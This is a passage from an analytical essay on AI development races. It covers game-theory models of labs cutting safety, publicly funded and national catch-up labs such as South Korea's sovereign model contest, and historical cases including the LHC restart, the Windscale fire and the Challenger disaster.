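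If sales raise the value of the lab's own safe win from 1 to 1.5, the lab cuts safety whenever *e* is above 0.25. Without revenue, the threshold returns to 0.5, so a lab with an enmity of 0.4 would stop cutting, as the patience argument predicts. But a government that sees AI as a contest with a hostile power might have an enmity of 0.8, and if it controls the lab's decisions, the lab will cut safety even without revenue. Funding matters less in this example than how much the lab or its patron minds losing.

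The scientists at a public lab may not much mind losing the race, and many would be glad to see a foreign university solve the problem first. If they decide when to release, the lab will behave as if its enmity, *e*, were low. Commercial labs vary too, since a founder who thinks a rival can't be trusted with powerful AI may have high enmity for reasons unrelated to sales.

The number of teams also matters in the full model. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity, both choose 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety, but five teams at that lower enmity would each choose only 0.4. Safety falls as teams are added because a team's own precautions only make a difference if it wins,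 and it wins less often against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and a 42 percent chance when everyone knows every team's. The leading team can keep full safety only if it is far enough ahead, and when capabilities are public, it knows when a rival is close.

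Publishing more does not necessarily make a public lab safer. Rivals can learn from a published benchmark score how close they are, but the score does not help them catch up. Gan considers a case in which every lab immediately publishes every capability finding. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This result requires every lab to take part without delay, so one public lab publishing its findings while its rivals keep theirs secret would not produce it.

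The enmity model simplifies the race to a single event in which every team has the same enmity and the first powerful AI decides everything. If later AIs can overtake the first one, losing is less serious and teams have less reason to cut safety corners.

### Adding a cautious public lab

A public lab might also change how the commercial labs around it behave. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

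If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together spend more of them on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. In its account of the work, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, presents this result as a challenge to the usual view that more competition is better.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. When there are fewer firms than this, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more, it expects to lose but still races, because dropping out would leave it even worse off.

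Suppose a firm gains 10 if it builds safe AGI, every firm loses 20 in a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent. The winner's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of four equal firms drops out while the others continue and the danger stays the same, its expected payoff is −8, because a disaster would hit it too. Staying in the race is better for the firm, with an expected payoff of −8 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 10 = −6.5.

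A subsidy that gives each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer in a market below the critical size, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous in a market above that size. A government that buys chips for a national champion could therefore improve safety in a race between two firms and worsen it in a crowded one, even if the champion behaves the same way in both.

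Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a publicly funded lab that puts safety before speed can help "in some environments". According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a lab could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Firms in the model also become more careful when a rival convincingly commits to going slowly.

The simple race above shows one reason why they might. If a public lab that works at full safety replaces the careless rival, and the chances of winning stay the same, losing becomes less bad for the private lab because the public lab won't cause a disaster if it wins. The private lab then cuts its own safety only if *e* is above 0.6, instead of 0.5, so a private lab with an enmity of 0.55 would switch from cutting safety to being careful.

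But the private lab only has a reason to relax if the public lab might win. The Harris School says Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, but Apertus, the Swiss public model, has no realistic prospect of beating OpenAI or Google. To have a chance, a public lab would need enormous computing power, which would make it another strong competitor. If it then became less cautious, it would make the race worse. In Gan's main calibration, going from three racing labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent.

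In Gan's model, rivals also slow down less than the careful lab does. When one of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. If the prize for winning is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway, rivals may even respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan's careful lab is also an existing competitor that slows down. A new public lab would leave all the existing competitors racing, so it would probably reduce the risk less.

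*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A lab that doesn't need revenue loses less money by waiting than one that does. Its own safety record would look excellent, but customers of the labs that released earlier would be the ones encountering the faults.

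### Would the public lab stay cautious?

Cautious public entry works in theory because the public lab actually values safety over speed. A government can write that priority into a charter, but a charter can't specify every test. The government that owns the lab decides whatever the charter leaves open, and it can usually change the charter too. Schneier and Sanders complained that commercial incentives overcame the founding missions of OpenAI and Anthropic. A public lab would face political incentives, which could be strongest when it had nearly caught up with the leaders and its caution would start to matter.

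*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how a government might reason at that point. Its model has a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. Nations enter the region because they prefer a small chance of surviving as the winner to certain ruin as the loser. A higher risk of catastrophe makes the region larger, so warnings about the danger don't slow anyone down. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that coming second means ruin, which is an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. A government that expected to live comfortably with another country's AI would have no reason to join such a race.

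RAND, an American research organisation, draws a milder conclusion from its own model of the race to AGI. RAND expects incentives to keep favouring faster development until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. If RAND is right, a public lab that put safety first would be working against its own government's incentives until there was an agreement with other countries.

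Rivals also have to believe that the lab is being cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and model the problem with two firms. In their model, once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop, provided the other stops too.

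In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stop by a definite point if each sees at once when the other stops. If they find out slowly, both may keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stops first gains nothing until its rival knows. The race also always ends in disaster when each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, even if both are sensible. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

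A public lab could find it easier than a commercial lab to convince foreign rivals that it is being cautious. It has less to lose from letting foreign inspectors see its computing records, and a legislature can require it to announce when it stops work. But a government that hopes for a military advantage will want secrecy, and rivals would have little reason to believe a secret lab's claims about its caution. Bengio's proposal for labs that several governments fund and no single one controls partly addresses this problem, because no government could quietly change a lab's mission on its own.

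### CERN's slow restart

The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build an AI lab modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Member governments fund CERN, which doesn't depend on sales. In 2008 and 2009, it had to decide how long to delay its most important machine.

CERN sent the first beam of particles round the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, on 10 September 2008. On 19 September an electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test, and a large amount of helium leaked into the tunnel. Nobody was hurt. Four weeks later, in its analysis, CERN (2008) said it would add new early warnings, better pressure relief and stronger anchoring before it ran high currents through the magnets again. It decided this before it knew why the connection had deteriorated.

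The restart then slipped several times. CERN Courier's *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008) gave early spring 2009 as the new date. By December the plan was summer 2009, and CERN had to take 53 magnet units out of the tunnel for cleaning or repair, according to CERN's *LHC to restart in 2009* (2008). In February 2009 a workshop recommended restarting late that year at an energy of 5 TeV (trillion electronvolts) per beam, as CERN (2009) announced.

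In August CERN lowered the energy as well. Engineers had been testing the 10,000 connections of the kind that failed. They repaired many, but some still had too much resistance in their copper parts for the machine to run at full energy. CERN planned to restart in November at 3.5 TeV per beam, raise the energy towards 5 TeV once the operators had more experience, and shut the machine down again before moving towards 7 TeV (*LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run*, 2009). The collider restarted, with collisions at 3.5 TeV per beam planned for the following year, according to eWeek's *CERN Restarts Large Hadron Collider*.

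The reduced energy is better evidence than the 14-month delay, much of which CERN could not avoid because the collider was broken. CERN's director general had called collision data the laboratory's "top priority" in December 2008, and a higher energy would have given physicists a better chance of finding something new. CERN still started at half the 7 TeV it was aiming for, so that its operators could learn to run the machine safely.

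CERN had less reason to hurry because losing to a rival would not have hurt it much. Physicists publish their discoveries for everyone to use, and CERN's main competitor, the Tevatron near Chicago, ran at only about 1 TeV per beam. In the enmity model, CERN had low enmity (*e*) and a comfortable lead. The damage from hurrying would also have fallen mostly on CERN's own magnets, unlike the damage from a dangerous AI model. A commercial company that owned the only collider of its kind might have been just as careful with it.

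CERN was also in more of a hurry before the accident than after it. According to Evans's *LHC Status Report* (2008), seven of the ring's eight sectors were ready for 5 TeV when the first beam went round on 10 September, but engineers had tested the eighth only up to 4 TeV. That sector failed nine days later. Starting the beam before finishing the tests was not clearly a cut corner, because the early beams were at low energy and CERN was still finishing the high-current tests when the connection failed. But CERN did not decide to add more protection until after the accident.

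## National mandates to catch up with the leaders

CERN could take its time partly because no other collider rivalled its own. Most state-backed AI labs are far behind their rivals, and some have a catch-up mandate, which is an instruction, tied to funding, to match the leading developers by a set date.

### Why a lab that is behind has less to lose

In the earlier race example, cutting safety from 1 to 0.8 raised a lab's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and the lab made the cut only if its enmity *e* was above 0.5. Suppose the cut still adds 20 percentage points and the rival's safety is still 0.8, but the lab starts further behind or further ahead.

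| Chance of winning with full safety | Chance if it cuts | Cuts if *e* is above | Risk of disaster with full safety | Risk if it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 6% | 20% |

The benefit of cutting corners is the same in every row. The lab takes 20 percentage points of winning chance from its rival, which is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × *e*, or 0.16*e*. But a fifth of the wins it would have had anyway now end in disaster. For a lab that starts with a winning chance of *p*, that loss is 0.2*p*, so the lab cuts corners whenever *e* is above 1.25*p*. This threshold is lower for a lab that was probably going to lose, because it has fewer wins to put at risk.

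The last two columns are less alarming. When the lab at the back cuts safety, the risk of disaster rises by only 2 points, compared with 14 when the leader cuts, because the lab's careless rival would probably have won anyway. If the leader keeps full safety, the lab at the back cuts only when *e* is above 0.3, but its cutting then raises the risk from zero to 6 percent.

The assumption of a fixed 20-point gain is doubtful. A lab with a 1 percent chance of winning won't get to 21 percent by skipping a few tests. With the rival's safety at 0.8, the threshold depends on the proportion by which cutting improves the lab's chances. If cutting raises them by half, the threshold is 0.5 wherever the lab starts. If it raises them by less than a quarter, say from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the lab never cuts. Being behind therefore adds the most pressure to cut safety when a lab is close enough for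 a shortcut to make a real difference, or when its managers believe it is.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, and whoever was further along when it ended won 100 points.

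A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People played Unsafe about as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent. The 10 percent group was added later.

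They then searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes what the player did in the first round (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when it doesn't (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

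The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so players who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without apparent risk. That matches race models in which only the first AI to arrive is dangerous, but a real lab that is far behind can still release something that hurts people.

Participants in the experiment risked only their own winnings, not harm to bystanders, and had no testers to overrule or ministry waiting for results. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would play Unsafe without one. The results make it more plausible that managers copy a careless competitor, but they are a poor guide to how much a national target would change what managers do.

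### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But describing the company's executive in the prompt as comfortable with risk had a larger effect than position and reversed the order, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 percent of the time and last-place players 50 percent.

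It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. They don't treat the models as substitutes for human participants, and the results are weak evidence of how a lab's director would act.

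Their paper does include a useful check on the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han had built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, to explain their human results. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model at its main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Real people showed no such drop, and the model fits their behaviour only when its simulated players act much more randomly, which makes it a less convincing explanation.

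### Knowing how far behind you are

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study what happens when rivals learn about each other's progress. They extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two states and add luck. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much luck matters. A weaker state can still win when this parameter is low, but the better-performing state always wins when it is very high.

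Learning about a rival reduces the danger if the gap between the two states is wide, because they compete less, but increases it if they are close, because they cut safety sharply. In the extreme case where luck plays no part and both know the gap, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.25 and the laggard 0.05. With a gap of 0.9, the leader chooses full safety. The laggard still chooses only 0.2, but this does no harm in the model because the laggard can't win.

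If each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts safety in the hope that its rival is weak too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of each state's capability is usually safer than this secrecy, except in very decisive races, where a small lead settles the outcome. They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and developers learn what works.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example of a country wrongly believing it was behind is the American missile programme. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built them quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that an imagined gap can speed up a programme, but weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers don't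 identify a test or safeguard that the Americans dropped.

In another version of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each controls only part of the risk. If neither knows its own capability and both contribute equally to the danger, at an enmity of 0.9 they choose 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's work can cause a disaster, unless they were already choosing maximum safety. This version is probably closer to the situation in AI, since several labs can release dangerous models.

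### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea's national AI plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its sovereign model project began with five teams. In January 2026 the science ministry cut two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It had planned to keep four, so it opened the vacant place to new applicants, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The startup Motif took the place and was eliminated in August.

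Edaily reports that the second round was worth 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. The ministry later published the full scores, which appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
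| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Safety was a small part of this scoring. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an international index of nine tests. The tests, listed in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026), cover skills such as coding, science and office work, and one also measures how often a model makes things up. None checks whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The other 15 came from a Korean benchmark covering seven areas, including safety (Money Today, 2026). If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100.

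Two points could matter in this contest, since only 1.6 separated first place from third. But the teams averaged about 13 out of 15 on the Korean benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so extra safety work could have gained a team little there. The experts may also have rewarded safety within their 35 points. Even so, a team had much more to gain from better coding scores or a better user experience.

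The contest also makes the teams race each other. None of them was likely to overtake OpenAI, and a lab that can't win has little reason to cut corners. But each had a good chance of beating its nearest Korean rival, and everyone could see the scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are most dangerous when rivals are close and know it. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that a place in the third round brought chips worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months.

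Motif was eliminated despite having by far the highest benchmark score. Experts and users both ranked it last. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. So the project rewards teams for pleasing users as well as for getting close to the frontier, which puts them under much the same pressure that a commercial lab gets from its customers.

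A dispute in August about cutting corners concerned benchmarks, not safety. People in the industry said that an American data company had offered to raise the teams' scores on particular tests. The operator of the international index found no sign of systematic memorisation. Critics replied that the operator sees only a model's answers and not its training, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Nobody proved that a team had trained for the test. Still, the company evidently thought teams would pay for higher scores, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict when funding depends on a score.

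Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, warned that giving such an index too much weight would direct the national budget towards scoring well on a foreign leaderboard. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) reports that Lee suggested using the index as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score. The index already counted for 25 percent, so Lee's proposal would not have changed much.

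The government has its own reasons to avoid bad news about the models. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, part of a research institute under the same science ministry, tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. It published the models' names and the kinds of test, but almost no results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that people in the industry suspect this was partly due to reluctance to expose the gap between foreign models and those in the national project. In June 2026 the institute began to publish more, and its director promised to release future results unless the company concerned refuses.

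### A target that moves

The project's target of 95 percent of the leaders' performance rises whenever the leaders improve. If the best model scores 60 on a test, a team needs 57. If a new model scores 70 while the team is still training, the team needs 66.5 and has to divide its final weeks between another round of training and the work it had already scheduled. Edaily reports that the ministry calls this a "moving target" and revises the project's goals every six months.

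By the autumn of 2026 the ministry doubted that the project could keep up. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had already said its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the existing project will now focus more on models for particular industries, and a separate programme will try to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The new programme starts in March 2027 and has a budget of 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion will buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips.

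This probably lowers the pressure on the three remaining teams, at least those that don't want a place in the new programme, because a product such as a bank's document assistant doesn't have to match the best model in the world. The government has also let its schedule slip, so its deadlines put less pressure on the teams than the deadline argument assumes. Nam reported in September that the ministry planned to choose its two finalists by the end of 2026, but by October, according to Lee, it expected to choose them in February 2027.

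The new programme could put more pressure on its participants. They will have to match the government's investment with private money, so they will answer to investors who expect a return as well as to a ministry that wants national standing. Bae has also said that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could become far wider, and a minister who believes that has high enmity, meaning a strong aversion to another country winning the race.

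### India and Britain

India's programme has a similar aim but was set up without elimination rounds like South Korea's, so a developer with a disappointing model didn't risk losing a scheduled contest. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a national model with subsidised access to about 4,000 advanced chips, and it later chose other developers too. Safety is a separate strand of the mission with its own research projects. This separation protects some safety work from the race between developers, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to delay a model.

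Britain has put less emphasis on building a national rival to ChatGPT. In 2025 its government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. The government also funds the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities. British officials can therefore call the programme a success even if no British model reaches a particular rank. Of the three designs, South Korea's is the most likely to create pressure to cut safety corners, because it ties a lab's survival to a ranking on a fixed schedule.

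### How dangerous is a follower's model?

All this may matter less when a follower is far from the frontier, because its models are too weak for a skipped test to add much danger. Such a follower can also learn from the leaders, who have already found many of the ways such models go wrong. South Korea's AI Safety Institute agreed in June 2026 to exchange testing methods with OpenAI, and the South Korean government has safety agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

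This is a good reply for most national models today, but it gets weaker as a catch-up mandate succeeds. If the leaders' abilities grow by 10 percent a year, a lab at 95 percent of their level is only about six months behind. Once the leading models can help a novice make a pathogen, that lab has about six months to prepare for the same problem, and it may need that time to meet its next target.

Safeguards also take work to copy. A lab can read about a method for refusing dangerous requests in an afternoon, but it has to train its own model to use the method and then pay people to try to break the safeguard. Leading companies keep some of their defences secret. If a follower publishes its model for anyone to download, users can remove many of the safeguards, and the lab can't take the model back.

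The reply fails most clearly once the leaders start to withhold abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. A criminal who can't get those abilities from the leaders will look for the most capable model without such limits, which could be a follower's. Even a lab in tenth place would then be offering abilities that the leader withholds.

South Korea's new programme is heading towards this kind of ability. According to Lee, Bae told parliament in October that the country needs frontier AI partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in Korean banks' software for engineers to repair will also be good at finding weaknesses to exploit. If the programme succeeds, its developers will need to test for this ability before release, but the first project's scoring gave them little practice in doing so.

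## Political deadlines and national prestige in reactors and spaceflight

South Korea's AI contest is too recent for anyone to have investigated how its managers treat an inconvenient safety test. Official inquiries have reconstructed such decisions for three accidents in older state programmes: the 1957 fire at a British reactor and the losses of two American space shuttles in 1986 and 2003. The organisations in charge had no shareholders, but they depended on politicians for money and had promised them results.

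### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

The British government built two reactors at Windscale in northwest England to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. In 1954 it decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well. Ministers wanted Britain to remain a leading power and hoped the bomb would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. They also had reason to hurry, because governments had begun to discuss a ban on nuclear tests that might come into force before Britain could prove its design worked.

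The bomb's designers wanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so engineers made it in the Windscale piles by placing cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy among the uranium fuel. Lithium absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor going, so the engineers also switched to slightly enriched uranium. When the weapons programme asked for more tritium, they redesigned the cartridges to hold more lithium and less aluminium. Fans cooled the piles by blowing air through the core, and both uranium and the lithium alloy can burn in hot air. The new loads left less room for error than the loads the piles were designed for.

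The graphite in the core also needed regular heating to safely release the energy it stored as neutrons struck it. On 7 October 1957, operators began one of these releases in Pile No. 1. The next morning their instruments suggested that the core was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. A cartridge burst and caught fire. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October and began flooding the core with water the following day. The authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside, as Flynn (2023) writes in *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*.

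The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, set up the inquiry into its own accident. According to Hansard (1957), when a member of parliament asked for an independent committee, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied that the Authority had already appointed a committee with his approval. Its chair, William Penney, ran the laboratory that designed Britain's nuclear weapons, which was the main user of Windscale's tritium. Another member worked at the Authority's research laboratory, and the other two were engineering consultants to the Authority.

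Penney's committee interviewed 37 people in nine days for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It blamed the accident on the second heating, which it thought the operators had applied too soon and too fast. It also criticised the pile's instruments, the lack of a proper manual for the procedure and the unclear division of responsibility among managers. The committee's task was to explain the accident and did not include judging the bomb timetable.

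On 8 November, the day Britain exploded its first megaton-range hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, Macmillan gave Parliament a less technical version of the report (Hansard). The government kept the full report secret until January 1988. Historians usually say Macmillan feared that evidence of British carelessness could harm his talks with President Eisenhower about nuclear cooperation. The public version emphasised the staff's errors of judgement, so the operators took more of the blame than the people who had reduced their safety margins.

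The argument that haste contributed to the fire comes mainly from later historians, especially Lorna Arnold, the Authority's own historian, who blamed the accident on a hurried original design, overstretched staff and the military's growing demands. The changes to the fuel loads are well documented, but their role in the fire is less certain, because nobody has settled whether a uranium or a lithium cartridge burned first. There is also no good evidence that anyone rushed the operators on 8 October because of the bomb tests. If the timetable affected them, it did so months earlier, through the cartridges their managers told them to load.

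Windscale kept one safeguard despite the hurry because the physicist John Cockcroft, who directed the research laboratory at Harwell, had insisted on filters at the top of its chimneys. Colleagues mocked them as an expensive delay and called them "Cockcroft's Follies", but the filters caught roughly 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*. Cockcroft had the standing to insist, and he was not responsible for finishing the piles on time.

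### Challenger and the promised flight rate

NASA won support for the space shuttle by promising to make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required frequent flights. An early plan had one launch a week. In 1985 NASA was still forecasting 24 a year by 1990, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, and the commission doubted that the agency could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

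The programme was short of parts and time well before the accident. NASA cut $83 million from the $285 million that shuttle managers said they needed for logistics. Of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger required, technicians took 45 from other shuttles. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that crews due to fly later in 1986 would not have had time to finish their training, and that somebody would have had to insist on a delay "for the first time".

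Politicians and paying customers both added to the disruption. NASA carried commercial satellites and moved them between flights when their owners asked. It also added Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson to crews at a late stage. Leonard Nicholson, a shuttle manager, testified that staff had complained about late changes, but that "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that the complaints carried little weight.

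Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal, or O-ring, had leaked hot gas in one of its booster rockets, which were made by a private company, Morton Thiokol. NASA had known since 1982 that the failure of a seal could destroy a shuttle. In July 1985, after a main seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a constraint that should have stopped further launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint six times in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the two senior officials above Mulloy in the launch process did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

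Frequent flights also left less time to learn from each one. Managers held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found more damage to the seals.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a teleconference to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), because no shuttle had flown with colder ones. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April. For Mulloy, a delay that long threatened the promised flight rate.

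Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Of that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This shift in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose engineers think a seal has a 20 percent chance of failing. NASA waits if they must be 99 percent sure that the launch is safe, but launches if they must be 99 percent sure that the seal will fail. Under the second standard, it would launch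 even if the chance of failure were 90 percent. Boisjoly had no data that could meet that standard, since tests had shown that cold made the seals slower to work, but no shuttle had yet been lost because of it.

Mulloy's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, then decided not to tell the next level of management about Thiokol's objection. At five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone had since agreed to launch. The launch director, the head of the shuttle programme and the head of spaceflight at NASA all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about them.

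Hardy had said during the teleconference that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The company therefore had something close to a veto, and gave it up within a few hours. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Hardy's remark had much effect on his thinking. Even so, the case complicates a simple contrast between state and commercial pressure. The flight rate was a political promise, but the last people who could easily have stopped the launch worked for a company that wanted to keep NASA's business.

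The commission found no sign that the White House or anyone else outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day. It rejected a rumour that NASA wanted the crew to speak during the president's State of the Union address. But politics could matter without direct intervention. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for a "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

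The commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, about the danger and failed to report it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a more gradual process, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". Each time damaged seals came back from a safe flight, engineers and managers accepted more damage as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her view that production pressure, hierarchy and a habit of following rules all contributed. If Vaughan is right, many of the people involved never felt that they were trading safety for time. Managers at an AI lab could also lower their standards with each release and sincerely believe they had not cut corners.

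### Columbia and 19 February 2004

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had lost patience. NASA tried to regain their trust with a plan that led up to the launch of a station module called Node 2, scheduled for 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the agency as on probation, at risk of losing political support for expanding the station later if it missed that date.

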